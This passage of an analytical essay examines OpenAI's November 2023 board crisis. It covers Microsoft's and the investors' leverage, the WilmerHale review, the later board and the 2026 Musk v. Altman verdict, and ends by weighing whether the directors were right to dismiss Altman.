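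The CMA found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director of the nonprofit. Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. One seat would not have given Microsoft a veto, because under the 2016 bylaws the same four directors would still have been a majority on a board of seven and could have removed Microsoft's director along with Altman and Brockman. But to keep the plan secret, they would have had to remove their largest investor's director, and they might have thought harder about consulting Microsoft first.

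### The offer to hire Altman and the staff

Microsoft's ability to hire OpenAI's staff did not come from its contracts with the company. Nadella's testimony and the trial exhibits show that Microsoft began preparing to hire them almost immediately. On Saturday morning, while Altman was talking to the board, Nadella texted him, "Call when done. I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, Nadella forwarded him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and would file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

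Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to take in the OpenAI team and match their pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at trial an offer of up to $29 billion. The lower figure may be an estimate and the higher one an upper limit. The lower figure was almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, and equals about $32 million for each of some 770 employees.

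Nadella's public offer on Sunday night covered only Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues. On Tuesday morning, Kevin Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. The employees who signed the staff letter had already assumed it would.

Nadella gave mainly defensive reasons for offering to hire Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's employees. He testified that he did not want the two men to start a separate company or recruiters to hire away the employees. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. In his deposition he called hiring them "definitely not my preferred thing", but said the worst outcome would have been for them all to join Microsoft's competitors. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and described the offer as a contingency plan (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

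Nadella had reason to put it that way, since Musk was suing Microsoft, accusing it of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity. But the preparations support Nadella's account. Microsoft did not need a subsidiary and a cost estimate in the tens of billions if it was only bluffing.

There is also evidence that Microsoft bargained with the board. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported on the Monday, citing people familiar with Microsoft's thinking, that the company would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent a repeat. Microsoft had just announced that it was hiring Altman, so these were in effect its conditions for giving him up.

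Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was probably both a real plan and a source of pressure on the board. Nadella seems to have preferred a working OpenAI under Altman, then the staff joining Microsoft, and last the staff going to Google or a start-up. Hiring everyone would have prevented the worst outcome, and the offer pushed the board to reinstate Altman whether or not Nadella intended it to.

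His least convincing claim is that he wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". Promising those employees other jobs had the opposite effect. The offer helped the board only in that the board would have kept its staff if it had been willing to take Altman back.

### Microsoft's part in choosing directors

In messages on 21 November, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed many more board candidates than the three he finally proposed. Nadella acknowledged objecting to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, GeekWire reported. Scott had suggested Gordon before Nadella pointed out his Amazon connection. Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 names, according to The American Bazaar, and none of them was on the first new board. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue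 Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, joined in March 2024.

Foxglove, a British group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, claimed in *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024) that Microsoft had forced the board to take Altman back and then appointed almost all of the new board. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff similarly accused a for-profit giant of "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Bret Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had appointed their successors.

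Nadella and Taylor were right about formal authority, but Altman was negotiating the settlement and clearly wanted Microsoft's consent. He asked its executives about the final three names, "can you guys live with it?" The results suggest that Microsoft had something close to a veto over candidates it strongly opposed, but much less power to get its own appointed. Greene and Gordon stayed off the board. Larry Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him too risky.

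Nadella also influenced the kind of board member Altman was considering. He testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety" and wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. That aim was reasonable for an investor but narrow for a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to humanity.

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer to the nonprofit's board. Observers can generally attend meetings and read board papers, but Microsoft's observer could not vote. The arrangement partly addressed Nadella's complaint that nobody had warned him. It might not have helped in November, though, when the four directors apparently acted by signing documents without a meeting. Microsoft gave up the right in July 2024, while the CMA was still investigating.

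### The venture capital investors

The venture capital firms also wanted Altman back, but they had much less to bargain with. Most had invested through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023 that valued OpenAI at $29 billion, according to *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). Together they bought about 1% of the company, which gave them a place in the order in which OpenAI would pay out profits, but limited leverage and no control. Because a tender offer buys shares from existing holders, the firms also had no further payments to withhold from OpenAI.

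Thrive Capital, OpenAI's largest investor after Microsoft, was in a stronger position because it had not yet paid for the employees' shares. It made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO*. This threatened the employees' money rather than the company's, so its main effect was to give the staff another reason to oppose the board.

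Sequoia Capital was in touch with Altman and willing to support whatever he and Brockman chose to do, according to a CNBC report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*. That could have included starting a new company, which The New York Times reported they were already pitching to investors. Sequoia's support therefore made it easier for Altman to leave as well as to return. Tiger Global reportedly joined the campaign for reinstatement, but nothing suggests that it had its own means of pressuring the board.

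Khosla Ventures was the most outspoken investor. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, said on Monday that he believed D'Angelo was unwilling to back down. He said there would be a smooth path if D'Angelo changed his mind, as Sutskever had, and "a multi-month legal battle" if he didn't.

Some of the firms were considering suing the directors, though Mathews found it unclear what they would allege. Their case would have been difficult because the directors could dismiss Altman without cause, owed their duty to the mission, and led a company whose investors had all agreed that its charter came before their returns. The investors might have argued that the directors had acted in bad faith or broken a contract, but Khosla estimated that a lawsuit would take several months. The staff were threatening to leave within days, and a court victory the following spring would not have brought them back. Even so,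 the prospect of a lawsuit could frighten the directors, who were unpaid.

Microsoft and the venture firms had different interests. If OpenAI's staff moved to Microsoft, Microsoft would have the people and a license to the technology, while the other investors would own part of an almost empty company. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff therefore gave those investors a stronger reason to press for Altman's return to OpenAI.

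### Would the board have won without the offer or the staff's threat?

In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played to the jury, Altman said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors. She said it made the staff's threat of a mass departure significantly more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She is a good witness to what moved the directors, although blaming Microsoft also makes their surrender look less like the result of their own mistakes.

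Without Microsoft, the staff could have stayed together only if Altman's start-up had quickly found money and computers. Microsoft's license would probably also have let them keep working with much of the same technology, which no other employer could promise.

Even without Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff, the researchers who built its models could have found jobs at other AI companies, and OpenAI would have struggled without them. Pressure on the directors had already led them to start negotiating on Saturday, before the offer was public, but it wasn't enough to make them give in, and they chose a new chief executive instead. Without the offer, the directors would probably still have lost, though more slowly and perhaps on better terms.

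The board would very likely have prevailed if Microsoft had made the same offer but the staff had been loyal to the board, or merely indifferent. Altman, Brockman and a few researchers would have gone to Microsoft, and its new subsidiary would have been a small competitor. Microsoft had no vote on whether to bring Altman back. It could have limited OpenAI's computing power or funding, but that would have hurt a company whose staff Microsoft still depended on.

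The staff's threat therefore mattered more than Microsoft's offer, and both mattered more than anything the venture firms did on their own. The threat and the offer were connected, since the letter named Microsoft as where the staff would go, and some people might not have signed without a job waiting. But the offer would have given Microsoft little leverage if the directors had kept the staff's support. Nadella would then have had strong reasons to work with Murati rather than wait for a few dozen people at Microsoft to catch up with OpenAI.

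## The outside review, the new board and the later accounts

Toner and McCauley had left the board partly in exchange for an investigation of Altman. The investigation's value to them, and to anyone else who wanted to know whether he had been honest with the board, depended on who ran it and what they did with the results.

### What makes a review independent

A board investigating its own chief executive often appoints a special committee, a group of directors who oversee that one matter. The committee hires an outside law firm to interview witnesses and read documents. *Crisis in the C Suite* (2021), a guide for directors by the law firm Skadden, describes this arrangement as typical. King & Spalding, another law firm, advises that whoever is in charge of an investigation is accountable for its process and outcome.

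The law firm can therefore be only about as independent as the directors who hire it. An outsider deciding how far to trust a review needs to know who commissioned it, which questions it covered, what evidence the investigators had access to, and how much of the findings the company published.

OpenAI's special committee retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. D'Angelo, the only other director, had voted for the dismissal that WilmerHale was investigating. Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers during the settlement talks, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end. That doesn't show they were biased, and Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, although he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.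 However, OpenAI's press office issued statements strongly in Altman's favor while the board was still investigating him, which the journalist Eric Newcomer found "weird", according to *An OA update*, a blog post from early 2024.

WilmerHale's scope and access were much better. It examined the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, and others it identified itself. It conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. This was far more evidence than the four directors had gathered before they acted, although a private law firm cannot compel anyone to talk, and OpenAI wrote only that "many" employees had cooperated.

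### WilmerHale's findings

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and reasons. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease management problems inside the company, and had not expected it to destabilize OpenAI. The review also found that they had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its AI development, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

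WilmerHale criticized the directors for acting on an "abridged timeframe", without giving key stakeholders advance notice, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman address their concerns. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The special committee, not WilmerHale, expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and recommended that the board endorse their return. The board, which apparently still had only three members, agreed unanimously, so D'Angelo was endorsing a chief executive he had voted to dismiss less than four months earlier. He may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty or decided that OpenAI could not survive a second attempt to remove Altman.

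### Why the findings leave the main question open

The bylaws had let the directors dismiss an officer with or without cause, so nearly any decision they made in good faith would have been within their discretion, and very little would have obliged them to dismiss anyone. Similarly, a company whose bookkeeper has twice misstated the accounts may dismiss the bookkeeper, but no law requires it to. Whether it should depends on how bad the errors were, whether they were deliberate, and who would do the accounts instead. WilmerHale's two conclusions likewise leave open whether the board should have dismissed Altman.

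WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does not mean the firm found no lies. No general rule obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive who has lied to it, so a law firm could find several lies and still conclude that the directors had a choice. The findings also give little support to Altman's critics. When WilmerHale called the November statement accurate, it confirmed that the directors had given their real reasons, but not that Altman had lacked candor.

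The published findings do not cover any specific incidents, though WilmerHale was well placed to settle some of them. It could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, and compared the deployment safety board's records with what Altman had told the directors. If it did either, OpenAI has not published the results.

### The missing written report

Many outsiders assumed that OpenAI was keeping a longer report private. *An OA update*, for example, put the chance that the full version would stay unreleased at 85%. In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that no written report existed. In an interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow explained that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He said that many people in the company and many legal experts he had spoken to found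 this extraordinary. He contrasted it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little unfair, because those were public companies brought down by accounting scandals, with stockholders and regulators waiting for an explanation.

Lawyers' standard defense of oral reports is that a written one can leak, damage people who had no chance to answer it, or become evidence against the company. OpenAI had reason to worry about this. Musk first sued it on 29 February 2024, eight days before it published the summary, and Sutskever's memo later became an exhibit. Privilege normally protects what a law firm tells its client, but a company can lose that protection by sharing a report too widely. Taylor has defended the review mainly by citing its conclusions, as he did after Toner's podcast interview.

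These are good reasons to keep a report confidential, but weaker reasons not to write one. Directors who joined later had no written report to read. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides the two directors who oversaw the review had received the briefing, and Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterward had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie. Farrow thought it was untrue but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. According to Farrow, some directors now say the briefing should have taken place.

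Farrow said that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, stockholders could demand the underlying documents under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law. Such requests mostly produce minutes and board papers, so oral briefings would leave stockholders fewer records to obtain.

### The board after the settlement

The board that took Altman back had three members. It more than doubled in size when OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings, and most of the later members joined within a year.

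| Date | Change | Directors afterward |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor (chair), Summers and D'Angelo form the new board | 3 |
| March 2024 | Altman returns; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman (former general counsel of Sony) and Fidji Simo (head of the grocery delivery company Instacart) join | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency, joins | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joins | 9 |
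| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joins | 10 |
| During 2025 | Simo becomes an OpenAI executive and leaves the board | 9 |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns, for reasons unrelated to the dismissal | 8 |

Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman would rejoin the board along with Altman, but OpenAI's announcement named only Altman. By the trial in May 2026, Taylor chaired both the nonprofit and the for-profit company that OpenAI had created in its 2025 restructuring, according to Wang.

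On paper, the new board could dismiss Altman more easily than the old one. In November 2023, all four directors other than Altman and Brockman had to agree. If a majority was still enough in March 2024, four of the six directors other than Altman could have removed him even if the other two refused. But all six knew that three of the four directors who removed him in 2023 had since left the board.

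The March 2024 announcement included a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline, new governance guidelines and a committee on mission and strategy. The conflict policy is an obvious response to problems like the Startup Fund, and the hotline might have given Murati another way to complain. The announcement listed no rule on what a chief executive must tell the board before releasing a product, although the guidelines may contain one.

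Critics doubt that the new directors would use their authority. Tech Brew, summarizing The New Yorker's investigation, wrote that the board "has been filled with Altman's allies". The directors' careers alone don't support this claim, since several were prominent long before they joined OpenAI. Farrow described a more worrying incident to The Verge. A director apparently wanted to vote against converting OpenAI to a for-profit, but after a lawyer at the meeting warned that opposition could trigger too much scrutiny, the vote was recorded as an abstention. OpenAI disputes this account. If it is true, outsiders cannot rely on the board's records to learn how much its members disagreed.

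### How reliable the later accounts are

OpenAI published little about the dismissal, so most of what is known comes from the participants and from journalists who interviewed them. Toner's May 2024 podcast interview was the first detailed account by one of the four directors. She was defending her own decision, and nobody cross-examined her, but she repeated many of her complaints under oath two years later.

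In May 2025, Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, and Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI. Altman gave Hagey interviews, while OpenAI did not take part in Hao's book. Readers usually can't check reporting that draws on confidential sources, but Sutskever's deposition allowed a small check of Hagey's. A lawyer read him two passages from an article she had published that March. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board less friendly to Altman, but said he had not expected the employees to cheer, as the article claimed. He had never spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. Her sources were right about his plans but exaggerated his expectations, which is reasonably accurate for secondhand information about what someone was thinking.

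Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI both questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, but he had forgotten a good deal. He also had a stake in OpenAI, which Wang reports he estimated at trial to be worth about $7 billion. When Musk's lawyer asked whether OpenAI was paying his legal fees, he said it probably was, "Because I don't know who else it would be." He had also founded another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. His shares gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, so his confirmation that he had accused its chief executive of lying is more persuasive than his testimony about Toner and Anthropic, which suited OpenAI's case.

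Farrow and Marantz had more material than anyone except WilmerHale. They interviewed more than 100 people over a year and a half, spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, and obtained both Sutskever's memos and notes that Dario Amodei had compiled. Some of their sources, including Amodei, compete with Altman, and others have money in OpenAI. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that they found "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of detailed patterns of behavior.

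According to Farrow, Altman attributed the complaints to a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, and acknowledged that it had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career. He conceded less in court. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", DW reported. He also told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to Wang. Altman could have meant all of this, since someone who tells people what they want to hear can mislead them without intending to. But he also had much more to lose by admitting under oath that he had misled people.

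The trial's best evidence is the emails and text messages, because people wrote them before they knew how the crisis would end. The testimony needs more care, because Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest and OpenAI's lawyers wanted the old board to look careless. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no conclusive evidence in that case either, and quoted the judge's remark that the trial would depend on "who the jurors are going to believe".

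The accounts agree that the directors acted on a pattern of conduct and that they handled the dismissal badly. A former director told Farrow and Marantz that the board was "very JV" (second-string), which fits Sutskever's description of inexperienced directors and WilmerHale's criticisms. But this agreement is weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests, because Sutskever, Toner and Murati supplied much of the evidence. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, and Farrow and Marantz relied partly on his memos, which were full of Murati's screenshots.

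The later accounts suggest that the directors worried about Altman controlling AGI, a concern that WilmerHale's published findings leave out. Field reports that Murati texted Altman on the Sunday after the dismissal, or early on Monday, that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Farrow and Marantz quote Sutskever as saying he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button". Murati's message is valuable evidence because the directors had just explained their reasons to her. It supports McCauley's later testimony that distrust of Altman mattered more because of the technology he might come to control.

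### Who began the effort to remove Altman

Toner, along with Farrow and Marantz, says that Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to the board. But Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote on 7 March that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before his dismissal. Field writes that, by some accounts, Murati "more or less started the internal conversation". Sutskever testified that he wrote his memo because the independent directors asked him to.

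Most of these accounts fit into a single sequence. Murati gave Altman her written complaints in September 2022. By about November 2022, Sutskever was considering Altman's removal but thought it was impossible. After the board shrank in 2023, he spoke to Toner and the other independent directors, who then asked him for the memo. The directors also talked to Murati, and by then Altman had tried to push two of them off the board. Sutskever was therefore probably the first to urge the directors to dismiss Altman, but he relied heavily on Murati's evidence, and the directors already had grievances of their own.

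It is harder to establish what Murati expected from her complaints. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, but Sutskever said he had discussed removing him with her for a long time. Sutskever also thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, though he could not definitely remember. If he did, she had good reason to guess what might follow. Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal, which suggests that Toner had expected her help.

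All three have reasons to favor their own versions. Sutskever and Toner look less responsible for a failed dismissal if Murati encouraged it. When Murati responded to the New York Times story in a note to OpenAI's staff in March 2024, she was still working for Altman and could not easily have admitted to wanting him gone. By the time of the trial, she was running a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and no longer needed his goodwill, but she still testified that she had wanted him to stay, which supports her account. She may have wanted the directors to make Altman change and been dismayed when they fired him.

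### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit produced most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal, although the dismissal was not the basis of his claims. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by building a business out of the nonprofit he had helped fund. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. A magistrate judge ruled that the events of November 2023 were relevant, so lawyers could question witnesses about them.

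On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the jury's finding, according to The Ringer (2026).

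A statute of limitations sets how long a claimant has to sue, often counting from when the claimant knew or should have known of the alleged wrong. According to The Ringer, Musk had two years for one claim and three for the other. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so even the longer limit reached back only to August 2021. By then OpenAI had been operating its publicly announced capped-profit company for more than two years.

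The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit. They did not decide whether anyone had enriched themselves at the charity's expense, and the court had not asked them whether Altman had been candid with his board. The verdict therefore does not show whether they believed Toner's, McCauley's and Murati's testimony.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that he had filed the appeal. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, thought an appeal would be difficult because a time limit is "usually a clear rule", as Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long* reports. Even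 if Musk appealed and won a new trial, jurors would decide what OpenAI's leaders had done with a charity's assets, and Altman's dealings with his board would again matter mainly as evidence of his credibility.

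## Whether OpenAI's board was right to act

Neither WilmerHale's published findings nor the verdict in Oakland settled whether the directors should have dismissed Altman. The question involves four judgments: whether the bylaws allowed the directors to remove him; whether what they had good reason to believe was serious enough to warrant removal; whether removal had a good enough chance of leaving OpenAI better off, given how employees and investors were likely to respond; and whether the directors carried it out well, which includes preparing for it, treating people fairly and explaining what they had done.

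A person can believe that OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Sam Altman and was correct about the problem, yet think firing him was unwise because it endangered the company. Someone else might think the board was right to fire him but handled it badly.

Hardly anyone disputes that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman. CNN's David Goldman wrote in *How OpenAI so royally screwed up the Sam Altman firing* that dismissing him may have been the logical solution, but that the way the board did it "defied logic" and risked more damage than doing nothing. In 2024, thezvi reported that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the problems with Altman were not severe enough for dismissal, although he considered the decision an understandable mistake. Achiam added that even if dismissal had been right, the directors owed everyone with a stake in OpenAI a convincing explanation.

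### The argument for removal

The case for removing Altman rests on four premises:

1. A board responsible for a mission depends on truthful reports from its chief executive.
2. OpenAI's directors had good reason to doubt Altman's reports.
3. Milder measures would have failed.
4. Removing him could succeed.

A critic could argue that the board needed accurate information but did not have to get it from the chief executive. The directors could have asked the general counsel and the deployment safety board to report to them directly, and required notice of every launch. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a skeptical essay about her 2024 appearance, argues that the ChatGPT launch was clear misconduct only if Altman broke an expectation the board had set. Customers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022, and the highest guess in a staff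 betting pool was that 100,000 people would try ChatGPT. A rule requiring notice of launches would have addressed the complaint about ChatGPT. It would not have helped with false statements, because part-time directors cannot check everything they hear, and the people they would ask worked for Altman.

Critics of the second premise usually object that the directors relied on unverified material. Sutskever more or less conceded this in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, where he said that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation". The directors had been considering the dismissal for more than a month, and they could have interviewed the three colleagues his memo pointed to in a few days.

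This objection weakens the memo more than the directors' own observations. The skeptical essay called the evidence that Altman had lied to get Toner off the board equivocal, partly because Toner was then the only named person making the accusation. McCauley has since testified that Altman misrepresented her views. If Altman lied to directors to change the board's membership, thezvi wrote, the board "absolutely needed to fire Altman". That rule is sensible, because a chief executive who can choose his supervisors by deceiving them is not really supervised. But it applies only if Altman lied, and the directors did not ask him for his side before they acted. They had good reason to doubt his reports, which is enough for the argument, but they had not shown that he meant to deceive them.

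The claim that milder measures would have failed is harder to defend. No public evidence shows that the directors ever formally told Altman his job was at risk. Objecting to him directly sometimes worked, as when he dropped the idea of contributing to Will Hurd's campaign. Toner has said, however, that two executives told the directors there was "no point in giving him feedback", because they did not believe he could or would change. Murati, who was almost certainly one of them, told staff in March 2024 that she had given the directors only "feedback Sam already knew". If so, Altman had long known about her complaints and had not satisfied her. But he could have ignored criticism from a subordinate much more easily than a warning from directors who could dismiss him.

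It is still uncertain whether Altman's removal could have succeeded, because the only attempt was botched and took place under unusually bad conditions. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* argues that the board had the ability to dismiss Altman but did not persuade the people whose support it needed, and that needing such support is a normal limit on any board. Jonathan Guilford of Reuters, quoted in Board Agenda's *OpenAI reinstalls Sam Altman as chief executive* (2023), was harsher. He wrote that OpenAI had designed its structure as a "kill switch" against developments that would profit investors but harm humanity, and that the switch did not work if using it put investors "into open revolt". If Guilford is right, even a careful dismissal would have failed.

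### Secrecy and the missing hearing

The directors gave Altman no hearing, did not prepare the staff or Microsoft, and had no successor who was committed to the job. Toner's answer to all of this is that Altman would "pull out all the stops" if he suspected anything, and would prevent the directors from voting.

The directors were probably right that Altman could have stopped the dismissal if he had known about it in advance. Removing him took the votes of all four directors who supported it, so he had to win over only one, and Sutskever changed sides within three days of the announcement. Had Altman learned of the plan a week earlier, he would have had a good chance of ending it with one conversation. However, a majority that fragile was also likely to break once several hundred employees objected, so the directors' reason for secrecy should also have made them doubt that the dismissal would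 last.

The board also had to weigh secrecy against preparation. Suppose that a secret, unprepared dismissal had a 30% chance of lasting, and that two more weeks spent checking evidence, briefing a few executives and finding a successor would have raised the chance to 70%, or reduced it to zero if Altman found out. If q is the probability of a leak, preparing is better when q is below about 57% (where (1 − q) × 0.7 is greater than 0.3). These figures are invented, but they show that a serious risk of a leak does not by itself justify skipping preparation. thezvi points out that the directors had already kept their discussions secret for weeks. Telling more people would have raised the risk, but the directors could have drafted a proper statement without telling anyone new.

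The need for secrecy also ended once the four directors had signed, because Altman then had no board seat and no vote. They could have given him examples and asked for his response when they told him of his dismissal. Fear of being blocked explains why they said nothing on Thursday, but not why they were still giving no examples on Saturday.

Whether the board was right to act also depends on how much harm a failed attempt would do. If failure would do as much harm as success would do good, the directors needed a better than even chance of succeeding. The failed attempt did turn out to be harmful. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. thezvi thinks it would now take "a ten times worse set of behaviors" to get Altman into as much trouble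 again.

### What the directors could have done instead

The board could have had an outside law firm conduct a formal investigation before deciding anything. WilmerHale's later investigation took three months. An earlier one would have tested Murati's account and given Altman a chance to respond, but he would have known about it within days. Thrive Capital would also have expected to be told before buying employees' shares, so employees might have blamed the board for delaying the sale.

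A written warning would have been less disruptive. The directors could have set out what Altman had to tell them and when, and said that they would fire him if he misled them again. If he had then broken those terms, employees and investors would have found the dismissal much easier to understand. But Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board only weeks earlier, and he might have formally complied with the warning while working to replace the directors who had signed it.

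The four could also have appointed new directors first. The board had been deadlocked over candidates, but once Sutskever sided with the three outsiders, they had the four votes to elect someone with experience of removing a chief executive. Doing so would have revealed that Sutskever had changed sides. A new director would have needed time to judge the evidence, and might have concluded that Altman should stay.

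A planned succession would have required the board to find a successor before removing Altman. Murati wanted him to remain, and two candidates turned the job down before Shear accepted it, so the directors would have had to sound out several people, any of whom might have told Altman. An orderly handover would also have required Altman's cooperation, which he had little reason to give.

The directors could have explained in detail why they were dismissing Altman. This would have exposed them to a defamation suit and might have exposed Murati as a source, but it would have stopped people from guessing at the reasons. Nadella suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News. However, an explanation might have persuaded fewer people than the board's critics assume. When Toner gave examples in 2024, the AI researcher Neel Nanda called them "absolutely damning" of Altman, while the pseudonymous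 commentator Roon asked, "How is it damning?" As thezvi observes, people tend to judge a long list of incidents by a single item, sometimes the weakest.

With the same four signatures, the directors could have taken the less drastic step of removing Altman and Brockman from the board while keeping Altman as chief executive. He could no longer have voted on who supervised him, and Toner's and D'Angelo's seats would have been safe from him. He would also have risked his job by fighting back. But someone the directors did not believe, and who was now angry with them, would still have been running OpenAI and supplying most of their information. The November settlement also left Altman without a board seat, but three of the four directors lost theirs as well.

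Removing Altman from the board and then ordering an investigation looks like the best of these options. The directors had enough evidence to justify drastic action, but they hadn't prepared well enough for an immediate dismissal to be prudent. Removing him from the board first would have protected its majority before he could respond, and the directors could still have dismissed him later with better evidence. Employees would have found it harder to justify a mass resignation over an inquiry than over a dismissal. The plan could still have failed, since Altman might have resigned in protest and taken his supporters with him.

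### Published verdicts

Some of the earliest verdicts rest on a guess about the directors' motives. Goldman assumed they thought Altman was moving so fast that he risked a global catastrophe. He also wrote that a board's first obligation is to its shareholders, which is wrong for a nonprofit because it has no shareholders. In Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid*, a management professor asks whether the board met its duty of care and writes that the board could reasonably question whether ChatGPT had sufficient guardrails. However, the directors' main complaint about ChatGPT was that nobody had told them about it.

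Governance specialists have mostly defended the board's right to act while criticizing how it governed. In *OpenAI’s Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–but They Made the Right Choice*, Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued in November 2023 that a nonprofit board has cause to act if it feels its chief executive is not fulfilling the mission. She also thought that Toner should have resigned before publishing her paper. Skeet acknowledged that outsiders did not yet know how Altman had misled the board, so her argument, like David Schizer's testimony for Musk, supports the directors' duty to act more than their reading of the facts.

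Fortune (2023) reported that Evan Epstein of UC Law San Francisco called the episode a "massive wake-up call" for a technology industry that tends to neglect governance. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, ask whether AI start-ups that write public goals into their structure risk neglecting ordinary governance. OpenAI is a good example, because its board had let vacancies go unfilled for months and had no reliable source of information besides Altman.

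OpenAI's leaders have mainly defended Altman's fitness for the job. After WilmerHale's review, Bret Taylor called Altman and Brockman "the right leaders for OpenAI", according to OpenAI. He and Larry Summers later wrote in The Economist that Altman had been forthcoming with them in six months of nearly daily contact. That is weak evidence about how Altman treated the previous board, since anyone would be careful with new directors after such a crisis. In a retrospective quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #10*, Altman called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

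The disclosures of 2025 and 2026 mostly reinforced what people already believed. After reading Sutskever's deposition, thezvi repeated his view that the directors had good reasons but executed badly, although he rated Altman "above replacement" to run OpenAI. Achiam responded to the same disclosures by defending Altman more warmly than he had in 2024, predicting that history would find him "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Gary Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* that The New Yorker's 2026 investigation had strengthened his long-running case against Altman. Sutskever came to regret relying on secondhand knowledge, but he did not regret his opinion of Altman.

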